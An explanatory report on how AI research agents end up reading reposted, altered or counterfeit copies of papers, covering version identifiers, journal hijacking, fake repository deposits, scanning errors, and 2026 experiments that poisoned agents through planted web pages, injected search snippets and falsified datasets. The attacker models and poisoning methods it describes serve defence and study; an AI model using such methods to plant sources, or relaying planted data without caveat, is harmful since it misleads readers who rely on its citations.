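# Checking whether an AI research agent has retrieved an authentic copy of a source

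## What a copy of a source is, and how AI agents come to read one

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) reports that such a product can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes. When the question is scientific, many of those pages hold papers, and the same paper is often available at several addresses, such as the publisher's site, a preprint server, a university repository or a personal homepage. The agent reads one of these copies and cites the paper. A reader of the report then assumes that the paper contains what the report attributes to it. That assumption is only safe if the text the agent read matches the text that the publisher or repository recognizes as authentic.

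### Work, version and copy

Suppose researchers post a paper about batteries on arXiv, the preprint server, reporting that a new coating makes cells last 1.8 times as long. Two months later they discover a calibration error and post a second version, in which the figure is 1.3. A journal then publishes the paper, still with 1.3, and more copies appear after that.

| Where an agent might find it | What is there | Identifier |
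|---|---|---|
| arXiv, first posting | Version 1 (figure: 1.8) | arXiv number ending in v1 |
| arXiv, second posting | Version 2 (figure: 1.3) | Same number ending in v2 |
| Journal's website | The published article | The journal's DOI |
| University repository | The manuscript as the journal accepted it | Sometimes a DOI of its own |
| Academic social network | A PDF that some user uploaded | Whatever the PDF has printed on it |
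| Summary website | A machine-made page about the paper | None |

The work is the paper itself. A version is one fixed state of the work, and a copy is one file or page that holds a version. The example has one work and four versions, though version 2 and the accepted manuscript may well be identical word for word. The PDF on the social network is a copy, but nobody can tell which version it holds without opening it, and perhaps not even then. The summary page is a new document about the work, not a copy of it, so an agent that reads only that page has not read the paper.

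Publishers and librarians have already settled much of this vocabulary. NISO/ALPSP (2006), a working group of a standards organisation and a publishers' association, defined the version of record as the one that a publisher formally and exclusively declares "fit for publication". Copies of it may sit on the publisher's site, an aggregator's site and several repositories at once, but they are all the same version. Changing only the format does not make a new version, so a scan of an accepted manuscript is still the accepted manuscript if the content is the same. An amendment by anyone other than the publisher does not count as a formal correction, so a checker can call a PDF edited in this way an altered copy rather than a newer version.

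NISO's *Journal Article Versions (JAV)* (2008) named seven stages, from the author's original to the corrected and enhanced versions of record. In a draft revision, NISO (2024) said that a single version of record had become less relevant now that preprints are so common. The publishers' trade association STM (2024) objected that the concept remains essential to trusted scholarly communication. This disagreement does not matter much for checking copies, because either way some organization is responsible for each text, and the entry and text it keeps are the authoritative record. That organization is arXiv for versions 1 and 2, and the publisher for the journal article.

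Persistent identifiers, which are lasting registered names for documents, help with the sorting, but less than people expect. arXiv numbers are fairly precise. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, every public version stays up permanently, and the number without a suffix leads to the latest one. But one number can cover very different texts, because arXiv files translations under the original's number and does the same with an author's repeated attempts at a famous proof, even if the content changes entirely.

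DOIs (digital object identifiers) do not correspond one-to-one with versions of a work. Crossref, which registers them for more than 24,000 member organisations, tells members to give a preprint one DOI and to use a second for everything from acceptance to the version of record. The accepted manuscript and the typeset article therefore share a DOI, although a copy-editor has worked on the text in between. A work can also have several DOIs. DataCite's *Preprints, post-prints and author manuscripts* describes how a repository may register a new DOI for a manuscript whose journal article already has one. CERN's *DOI versioning* describes a repository that has a DOI for each version and another for all versions together, which leads to the latest. A DOI on a PDF proves nothing by itself, because anyone can type one there.

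### The four conditions of a copy

A faithful repost has the same content as the version it reproduces but is hosted somewhere other than the authoritative location, with or without permission. A degraded copy has lost something by accident. For example, character recognition might drop a decimal point from a scan, so that a coating that makes cells last 1.3 times as long appears to make them last 13 times as long. An altered copy is a real document whose content someone changed on purpose, for instance by replacing the coating named in the paper with a company's product. A counterfeit has the journal's layout and the names of researchers who did not write it.

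A degraded copy and an altered one can look identical. If a copy has 13 where the original has 1.3, the cause could be a scanning error or deliberate tampering, and comparing the texts reveals only the difference. Finding the cause takes other evidence, such as whether decimal points are missing throughout the file or only where the change benefits someone. A counterfeit differs from both because it has no authoritative text to match. If it uses a real DOI, the record for that DOI describes a different document.

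Where a copy is hosted does not determine its condition. A PDF on a pirate site can match the original exactly, and a publisher's own scan of an old article can be hard to read.

### Authentic, current, true

A copy is authentic if it is the document that its title and byline name. People easily confuse this with whether the copy is the current version and whether its claims are true. Checks on a copy can establish that it is authentic and current, but not that its claims are true.

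arXiv's copy of version 1 of the battery paper is perfectly authentic, and its figure is one that the authors have given up. An agent that cites 1.8 has a genuine source and the wrong number. Retractions produce the same trap in a worse form. Crossref advises publishers to leave a retracted document unmodified, to issue a separate notice with its own DOI, and to add "RETRACTED:" to the title in the original's record. A PDF that someone downloaded the year before carries none of this. Withdrawal on arXiv creates a new version with no full text, while the earlier versions stay readable. In each case the warning is in the record and not in the file, and this is why STM wanted the revised standard to say that readers must know whether they have the most recent, authoritative version.

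A copy from the official address can also be out of date. For example, one copy of Crossref's guidance on versions came from Crossref's site in 2026, and another came through a university library's proxy server late that year. They match nearly word for word, but only the proxy's copy recommends a "new" tool for registering updates. Presumably Crossref edited the page in between. An agent that had saved the earlier copy and preferred it because it came from the official site would have had the older text.

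An authentic and current paper can be wrong, and a counterfeit can happen to contain a correct figure. If five copies of the battery paper all give 1.3, that is good evidence that the original paper reports 1.3, but the extra copies add no evidence that the figure is correct.

### From question to citation

Research agents differ in many details, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as converging on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesise. At almost every step, an agent can lose track of which file it has, where the file came from and which version it is.

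An agent starts by searching for the source. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formalises a minimal design in which the agent can search, fetch a page or stop, and a search returns a title, an address and a snippet for each result. Every copy of the battery paper has the same title, and the address and snippet need not identify the version. Often the search engine has already narrowed the choice. Google explains in *What is canonicalization* that it groups pages with the same or very similar main content and picks one address to represent them, so an agent may never learn that there were other copies. Google also warns, in *Fix canonicalization issues*, that if attackers break into a site and insert a redirect or a hidden tag that names another address as the preferred one, its algorithms may choose the malicious address over the original.

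The agent then downloads the source. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves the content, extracts the text of PDFs automatically, and returns the address, the content and the time of retrieval. The result has no field for the version. The content may come from a cache, so it may not be the latest at that address, and if the developer has set a length limit, the tool cuts off anything beyond it. In the newer release, the model can also write code that filters the text before reading it. This saves money but could easily remove the first page, where an arXiv stamp or a journal's name would be.

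For a PDF, the tool's response includes the file in encoded form, so the program around the model could store it and compute a hash, a short value that in practice changes if any byte changes. For an ordinary web page, the response contains only plain text. A builder who keeps only the extracted text discards the file and can no longer check its hash or signature.

Some agents read a third party's conversion of a paper instead of the original file. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026), for example, is a service that converts arXiv papers into structured objects. An agent can open the header first, then a section, then a piece of evidence, which reduces how much it has to read. However, an error in the conversion would reach every agent that uses the service.

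The agent then takes notes, which begin to replace the source's own text. *MuninAI* (2026), a research system for groups that run their own models, retrieves about 100 candidates and selects 25 to 30 for full reading. Its documentation lists three steps that lose information: from quote to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. Each note has fields for the claim, value, unit, supporting quote, reference and sub-question, so a version number could go only in the reference. The system does record whether it read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. In the design of *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract passages, an aggregator turns these into short reports, and the writer composes the final text from those reports.

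When one agent reads a source and passes a summary to the next, what it noticed about the source may be lost. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models sets of pages that all traced back to one weak origin. GPT-4o, now an old model, recognised the weakness in 97 of 100 cases when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers described the claim as established. That number fell to 3 when GPT-4o's own label was attached to the summary. The experiment tested weak origins, not bad copies, but a remark such as "this PDF may be version 1" would be passed on in the same way. The remedy of keeping such information in a field separate from the summary looks applicable here too.

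The agent writes its report last. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that logs of the run record queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but not which source supports which claim. An auditor may therefore see that the agent opened two copies of the battery paper but be unable to tell which one the figure of 1.8 came from.

### Why agents end up on reposts

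AI agents probably read copies mainly because they cannot reach the original. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AI tools search for 102 known articles that mention a particular weather pattern. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42 without library access and 82 after a login to a university library. Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79.

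The tools also met obstacles other than subscriptions. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The site allowed Codex access, and Codex found 8. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA. Older articles in one journal were online only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match. The study counted the articles each tool named, not the copies it read, so it provides good evidence that originals are hard to reach but little evidence of how often an agent then reads a repost instead.

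The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reads only openly accessible repositories, and only about 50 to 55% of biomedical papers are open access. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, expect agents' research to leave out papers that are behind paywalls or closed to machines. But an agent could still read a reposted copy of such a paper, which the publisher does not control.

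Blocking has also become more common. Cloudflare, which routes over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Many of the blocked crawlers collect training data, so such figures don't always reflect a barrier to research agents. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, but only 6.5% blocked the one that fetches pages at a user's request. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a more worrying pattern in May 2025, when 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The comparison applies only loosely to journals, but if it holds at all, the sources most worth citing are the most likely to block an agent.

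The tools also restrict what an agent can read. Anthropic's fetch tool cannot read pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. It also opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, a search or an earlier fetch, so an agent that knows the battery paper's DOI cannot construct the publisher's address from it and open that. If the search found only the copy on the social network, and that copy contains no link to the original, the agent reads that copy.

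### Who might plant a bad copy

A copy can be degraded without an attacker. For copies that someone degrades deliberately, Luo and colleagues classify attackers by what they control. This affects which checks could detect the change.

The weakest attacker can publish pages but does not know the user's question and cannot set the search ranking. Such an attacker can still post an altered PDF of the battery paper, or a counterfeit under its authors' names, and wait for an agent to find it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how easy it is to post on 22 publishing platforms tied to domains that AI search services cite. On 15 platforms, the barriers to opening an account and posting were low or medium, and on 18, a post went up within minutes or with no visible review delay. They also paid $14 for a marketing service that produced 13 posts on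 a made-up research topic. These platforms host ordinary posts, so the results apply more to fake summary pages than to fake PDFs.

An attacker who edits existing pages, such as forum threads or encyclopedia entries, does not have to compete for ranking, because those pages already rank. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) is about this case. The attacker could change a link in an encyclopedia's reference list to point to the altered PDF. They still could not alter the journal's or arXiv's own copy, so comparing the PDF with the authoritative record would expose the change.

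That safeguard weakens once the attacker controls what the agent receives. Someone who buys an advertising slot or compromises a search proxy can insert a bad copy among the results, whatever its rank. Someone who controls the search service, the crawler, a tool server or a sub-agent can also deliver altered text under the publisher's genuine address. An agent that checked only the address would miss the change, and if it fetched the authoritative record through the same tool, the attacker could alter that too. The agent then needs a second route to the document that avoids the compromised tool. None of the 34 primary studies that Luo and colleagues coded examined this strongest kind of attacker.

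## The kinds of bad copy found in practice

In the frauds that researchers and journalists have documented, people opened accounts on preprint servers or bought domain names that looked like a publisher's, which is far easier than taking control of a search service. They usually wanted citations or fees from authors, and apart from one experiment, none of the cases below seems to have been aimed at AI systems. But an agent that searches by topic can find these documents as easily as a person can.

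### Rewritten preprints

Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions and research misconduct, describes one case in *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* (2026). Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking on Google Scholar who had cited her when she found a paper that looked like her own. It was on SSRN, a preprint server owned by Elsevier, and read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase her team's preprint and change nothing else. O'Brien and her co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, found that none of the paper's six listed authors exists, though three had the real authors' affiliations.

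The fake was detected because many of its references had nothing to do with its subject. One researcher gained more citations from these references than anyone else. Liebel looked at one of this researcher's papers, which had 91 citations at the time. Four came from papers published by two computing societies, and nearly all the rest came from preprints. These preprints included 15 fakes on SSRN, and Liebel quickly found the earlier paper that each one rewrote. SSRN has removed all 15, but nobody has established who uploaded them. The researchers who gained citations deny any involvement, and one says that he reported the fakes himself.

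To find the originals, Liebel searched Google Scholar for terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. Older rewriting software was easier to catch because it changed technical terms too, such as by turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) attributes such wording to the misuse of software for translating, rewriting or generating text. A newer model keeps the technical terms, so the result reads normally, but searching for those terms leads to the source.

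A hash would not help with a fake like this, since the wording differs throughout. SSRN's record would not help either, because it accurately described the fake as a document SSRN held. The greatest danger for an agent is probably double counting. If someone rewrote the battery paper under other names, an agent could find two papers by different people that both give 1.3, and report that two groups had reached the same result. Citation data can also mislead an agent. Liebel opened every arXiv paper listed as citing the researcher's work and found that none of them referred to it.

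Reposting is often harmless. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, for example, reprints the Retraction Watch article almost word for word, with attribution, and adds a reference that identifies the plagiarised preprint.

### Cloned journals

A hijacked journal is a fraudulent website that uses the title, ISSN (a journal's registered serial number) and other details of a real journal to collect publication fees from authors. Lists of hijacked journals have documented more than 400 cases since 2012 (Abalkina, 2025, *Journal hijacking*). Abalkina, who co-founded one of the lists, writes that hijackers prefer small journals, print-only journals and journals in local languages. If the real journal has no website, a search can find only the fraudulent one.

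Large publishers are rarer targets, but the clones can be very good. In November 2024 Retraction Watch reported that a company called Springer Global Publication, which has no connection with Springer Nature, had cloned 13 journals from Elsevier, Springer, the American Medical Association and others. The pages looked like the originals, down to the pop-up about cookies, but the domain names were different. The clone of Elsevier's platform, "sciencedirect", had an extra "s" at the end of its address. The DOIs were registered with Crossref, but they all began with the company's own prefix, 10.70706, instead of the publisher's. Two of the listed DOIs contain the year 2023, but the company registered its domain in September 2024, so it had probably backdated those papers.

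Many clones are cruder. Abalkina describes some with DOIs that start with 12, 16 or 20, although every real DOI starts with 10. Others have an archive of past issues that the hijackers filled with copied or AI-generated articles. In some, the archived articles are behind a paywall and probably do not exist.

Checking the domain name does not help when the hijacker has taken over the journal's own address. After the *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing, a fraudulent publisher registered its expired domain. The new owner accepted hundreds of papers in different disciplines, and Web of Science, one of the main citation indexes, listed them. An agent that compared the address with an old citation would find a match. A better sign of the hijacking is that a law journal had begun to publish work from other fields. A saved copy of the site from 2019 shows what was there before.

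Indexes can even lead a careful reader to the wrong site. In an earlier study, Abalkina identified 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus, Elsevier's citation index. Scopus had indexed unauthorized papers for 33 of them, had a compromised link to the journal's homepage for 23, and had both problems for the other 11.

It is harder to say how many people or agents read these papers. *Hijacked medical journals and the risk to scholarly integrity* (Pallás, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2026) reports web traffic data from Semrush for 380 hijacked journals. More than half were active, and their visitors came mainly through email, search engines and AI tools. Many of those visitors were presumably authors looking for somewhere to publish, so the traffic is a poor measure of how often anyone relied on a fake paper.

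*Hijacked medical journals rank first via search engine optimization* (2025), a smaller analysis of six such journals, is closer to what an agent would encounter. Despite its title, it reports only that searches for certain medical keywords returned the journals' content among the top 20 results. That ranking is still high enough to matter for a system such as MuninAI, which starts from about 100 candidates.

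### Real names on invented papers

In September 2024 a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, to write a newsletter article about his recent paper on global business strategies. Spinellis had written no such paper. *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026) reports that the paper was in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*, a fairly new journal, and that Spinellis, an expert in mining data repositories, examined all 220 of the journal's papers and published a case study.

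In the largest group Spinellis found, the journal had typically generated the papers with AI and published them under the names of scholars who knew nothing about it. Other papers, also often written by AI, carried the names of people who had paid for authorship. Only a minority were real research by real scientists. The fake paper under Spinellis's name had already been cited three times.

Some of the supposed authors had died before their papers came out. A checker can look that up, and several such papers in one journal are hard to explain innocently. Spinellis also ran a few papers through an AI detector, which rated some of them as up to 100% machine-written. This is weaker evidence, because honest authors also use AI to write.

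A similar fake came to light in April 2026. Someone had put the cardiologist Eric Topol's name on a paper in the *Journal of Digital Health Implementation* and listed other real scientists as its editors without their knowledge. Topol, who has more than a million followers on social media, raised the alarm, and within hours the paper, the journal and the publisher had all disappeared. A fake under a less famous name would probably have stayed up longer. Without a saved copy, an auditor can't tell whether a dead link in an agent's report means that the source was a fake or that someone moved the page.

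Both frauds came to light through the person named on the paper, whom an agent usually can't ask. Dominy recommends checking whether the ISSN is legitimate, the DOI is valid, and PubMed or Google Scholar has indexed the paper. These checks would catch a careless fake, but a valid DOI is now very easy to get.

### Repository deposits with real DOIs

Anyone with a free account can create a DOI on CERN's Zenodo repository (404 Media, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*). *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports 1,655 Zenodo records with working DOIs and invented authors. The uploader had labelled them as articles from the *Journal of Functional Materials* or the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, neither of which has an entry in Crossref.

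Language models asked to invent an expert tend to give the same few names. Across 30 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time. Brzozowski and Chung first searched for such names on ResearchGate, an academic social network, and found fake papers. They then searched Zenodo for two journal titles from their collection, without using any author's name. Elena Vasquez was still the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

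The records themselves contain better evidence than the names do:

| Field in the record | Who fills it in | What the fakes had |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | The uploader | A title that Crossref does not list |
| Publication date | The uploader | A year from 2020 to 2023 |
| Time of DOI registration | DataCite's server | March or April 2026, in 99% of cases |
| Related identifiers | The uploader | Nothing, so no link to a publisher's DOI |

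The registration time is the most useful of these because the uploader cannot change it. An author may deposit an old article years after a journal published it, so a late date alone is not suspicious. But the journal's own record should then exist, and here there was none. The empty field is weaker evidence than Brzozowski and Chung suggest. They write that legitimate deposits of published papers always link to the publisher's DOI, but their search returned only six legitimate papers for comparison, and an honest author could leave the field blank.

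Their counts are also slightly off. They give 991 uploads for March and 666 for April, which is already two more than the total. This doesn't change the conclusion that someone automated the uploads.

Both journals' websites display real ISSNs, one of which belongs to *Functional Materials*, a Chinese journal that Scopus has indexed since 1993. A checker would therefore catch the fake by looking up which journal the ISSN belongs to, but not by confirming only that it exists. The websites also issue their own DOIs, which do not resolve. Whoever uploaded the papers to Zenodo gave these invented journals working DOIs.

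A blocklist of names would be a poor defence because real people are called Elena Vasquez and newer models produce the name less often. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it in 10% of answers. Brzozowski told 404 Media that the names may soon no longer identify which model wrote a text, as pages containing them enter the training data of every model.

So far the Zenodo records seem to have had little influence. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, had indexed none of them, and Brzozowski and Chung report that real papers were not yet citing them. But an agent that searches Zenodo or DataCite directly could still find them.

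### Scanning and conversion errors

In 2022, a Russian chemist who comments on papers under a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on treating wastewater. There is no such technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates fraudulent papers, then found the phrase in several other papers and suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. The article has "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them.

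*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two scanned papers from the 1950s, both in *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also reports that two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently because of a translation error, as the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

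Language models had also learned the nonsense phrase. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely picked it up from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used for training.

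People often tell this as the story of one bad scan that spread through the literature. The evidence for that is thinner than the story suggests. The translation error is enough to explain the Iranian papers without any scan. The models could have learned the phrase from the scans, from those papers or from both, and the tests cannot separate these. It seems likely to me​that

 language models helped the phrase spread in the 2020s, but neither account follows it from the 1959 page into any particular later paper.

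In the old articles, only the extracted text is wrong, but that is often all an agent receives. The error is easily caught by checking the page image, which is undamaged, and reading down the columns to see that the phrase is not there. Comparing a copy of a newer paper with the publisher's version would not help, because that version contains the phrase too. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and later issued a correction. A paper can also differ between two official formats. Readers commenting on the Retraction Watch article found the phrase in the web version of a 2020 paper's abstract but said it was not in the PDF.

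Newer conversion software makes errors that are harder to notice. Vision-language models, which produce text from images, are increasingly used to transcribe scans. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), whose title refers to the character error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, tested them on historical Uruguayan documents. Where a passage was too damaged to read, most of the models shown wrote plausible words anyway, even when instructed to mark it as illegible. Different models invented different words for the same spot, so a checker could transcribe a scan with two models and look closely where they disagree.

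Damaged characters can also cause errors in the undamaged words around them. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), researchers altered about 5% of the characters in a text and counted errors in the words they had left alone. With scrambled letters, vision-language models' error rate on those words rose to as much as 7.3 times its level on clean text, compared with 1.2 to 2.7 times for traditional character recognition. Accuracy on clean text did not predict how well a model would handle the damage. Gemini 3 Flash and the small model Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean text, but with scrambled letters nearby the rate rose 1.2-fold for Gemini and 6.3-fold for Qwen, to roughly 2.2%. Scrambled letters are not the same as a faded scan. The risk is mainly with older literature, because most recent papers have a text layer that needs no transcription.

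### Altered copies of genuine papers

None of these cases involves someone changing a result in a genuine paper and passing the file off as the original. The rewritten preprints come closest, since their makers changed the wording, author names and references of real papers. But they presented the altered versions as new papers, apparently to add citations rather than to change the findings. The cloned journals also appear to have reused text from elsewhere under new titles.

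The cases above don't show that altered copies are rare, and they give no basis for estimating how often copies of real papers are altered. Those frauds came to light because something visible was wrong, such as an unexpected citation, a strange phrase or a professor's name on a paper he had never written. A PDF of the battery paper with 1.3 changed to 1.8 would have the right title, authors and references, and nobody would receive an alert. Altering a copy is easy, and researchers have tested planted and edited pages on agents in controlled experiments.

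### Bixonimania, an authentic source for a false claim

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who look at screens too much. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints about the disease, and filled the preprints with clues that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. In at least one of the preprints, the team stated outright that all of it was made up.

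Chatbots still described bixonimania as a real disease. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on *Nature*'s report, writes that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of the questions mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light, not the disease. The first preprint is dated 26 April, so some of these answers may have been based only on the blog posts.

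The disease then appeared in a journal paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), which reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Its discussion section described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper in March 2026, sixteen months after publication. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), identifies three irrelevant references in the paper, one of them to a fictitious disease, and states that the authors disagree with the decision.

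Either preprint would have matched the server's record exactly, because nobody had tampered with the files. Looking up the lead author might have raised doubts about the preprints, but not about the *Cureus* paper, which had real authors, a real hospital and a real journal. Until the paper was retracted, an agent that cited it for bixonimania would have had an authentic and current source. To discover the problem, the agent would have had to follow the reference to the preprint and read as far as the acknowledgements, which a tool that extracts only the relevant passages might well leave out.

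## How often a bad source changes an agent's conclusion

An altered copy misleads the reader of a report only if the agent opens it and relies on it. How much checking a task needs therefore depends on how often agents retrieve a copy instead of the original, how often they retrieve a planted source when one exists, and how often their conclusions follow it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often agents retrieve planted material and how it affects their reports, but there is less evidence on copies, and it is older.

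### Landing on a copy

The best-known test, from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, used news articles. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) reports that researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

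Many of the errors in that figure were wrong articles or broken links, so it doesn't measure how often the tools cited copies. For example, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. CJR gives only examples of cited copies. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper, and the free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial republication of one. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's version of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked its crawler. In the Tow Center's earlier test of ChatGPT, from November 2024, ChatGPT was asked where a quote from a New York Times article came from and cited a website that had plagiarised the whole article.

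The closest figure to a rate here is three in ten, but ten articles from one newspaper are too few to generalise from. The researchers also ran each query only once, on tools that are now almost two years old. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Barely Cites Syndicated News Or Press Releases* describes a much larger analysis by BuzzStream that points the other way, though only for press releases. Syndicated press releases hardly appeared among the 4 million AI citations it covered. Other pages can easily replace a press release because they usually cover the same news, but they can't replace a paper that the user asked about.

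There seems to be no comparable figure for scientific papers, so any estimate has to be based on what agents can reach. In the literature search by Al Kalbani and colleagues, a library login sharply raised two coding agents' totals, and the results suggest that the rate varies a lot by publisher. Of 62 articles on Wiley's platform, Codex found 21 without the login and 53 with it. An agent without a login that needed one of the other 32 would have to find a copy elsewhere or do without. Claude Code found nothing from five of the seven publisher groups before the login. Anyone who runs an agent can get a better number by logging the address of every paper it opens and counting how many belong to the publisher or the official repository.

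### Retrieving a planted source

To test whether AI search services would pick up invented material, Liu and colleagues posted articles about a made-up concept on platforms the services already cite. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 services had cited the articles, after delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. The posts also contained distinctive names, phrases or numbers, which appeared in up to 65.7% of a service's later answers.

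The platform mattered a great deal. Posts on a self-hosted WordPress site remained uncited after a week, even when there were 40 of them. The made-up concept may also have been a favourable case, since posts on the other topics mostly went uncited, according to Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*.

A second live test covered more topics. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 "data voids", which are subjects with little or no reliable material online, and published a single page on each. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro used, cited or listed the page in 31% of cases. The share rose to 42.3% when the page was on an established site or on a new site the researchers had submitted to search engines. Only 26.8% of the planted content that the tools cited or used came with a warning.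 Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at best.

Retrieval was much more frequent in a laboratory experiment with agents that look for data. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested what happens when someone alters a public dataset and uploads the result as a dataset of its own. They chose five topics:

- discrimination in hiring
- immigration and fertility rates in Europe
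- police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia
- the safety of self-driving cars in California
- the effect of generative AI on people's motivation

For each topic, the researchers took real data and made two false variants, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it. Each variant came with documentation that argued for its false finding.

The agents were Codex (running GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each agent received three prompts per topic, ranging from one neutral sentence to a detailed request for a critical analysis. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the prompts, none of which pointed to a dataset. Running every combination five times gave 450 runs.

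The agents downloaded the planted variant in 379 of the 450 runs (84.22%). The real-world rate is probably lower. To keep false data off the public internet, the researchers stored it in private repositories and gave the agents a tool that searched GitHub, Hugging Face, the Open Science Framework and Kaggle. They told the agents to use this tool before looking elsewhere. Gyevnár and colleagues doubt that this inflated the rate, because the tool also returned many genuine datasets and agents still looked for datasets in a spot check without the instruction. The spot check is good evidence that agents look for data unprompted, but weaker evidence that they would search those four sites first and find the same file.

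*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* reports the other main experiment, which tested an attack called WARP. The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. For each system and topic group, they picked the user-written page, usually a Reddit thread, that the searches had returned most often. They posted nothing on the web, but simulated the attack by having software add about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business to the page's search snippet whenever it came up again. The added words reached the system in 57 to 76% of runs.

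Even within this experiment, the rate depended on the subject. For supplements for weight loss and muscle growth, hardly any user-written pages recurred across questions, so the added words almost never reached a system. In a later test with a more varied set of 460 questions about supplements, the added words reached Co-STORM 21.5% of the time.

Commercial products could differ even more. The WARP study counted the sources they cite but did not attack the products, since that would have meant putting false content on real websites. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's.

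### Following a planted dataset

Gyevnár and colleagues counted a run as a full success for the attacker if false results from the planted data reached the agent's statistics or conclusion, and the agent neither noticed a problem nor added a caveat. This happened in 223 runs (49.56% of all runs, and 59% of those in which the agent downloaded the data). In another 9.78% of runs, the false results appeared, but the agent added a caveat or partly detected the problem.

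This definition is a little broader than the paper's summary of it, which refers to poisoned conclusions. It also includes cases where a false statistic appeared in the analysis but not in the conclusion. Counting conclusions alone, the rate was 61.33% with the shortest prompt and 26.67% with the critical one.

| Agent | Full success for the attacker | Agent flagged the planted data |
|---|---|---|
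| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

This ranking is a poor guide for choosing an agent because the models change every few months. By the time Al Kalbani and colleagues ran their searches in July and August 2026, Codex was using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code was using Claude Opus 5.

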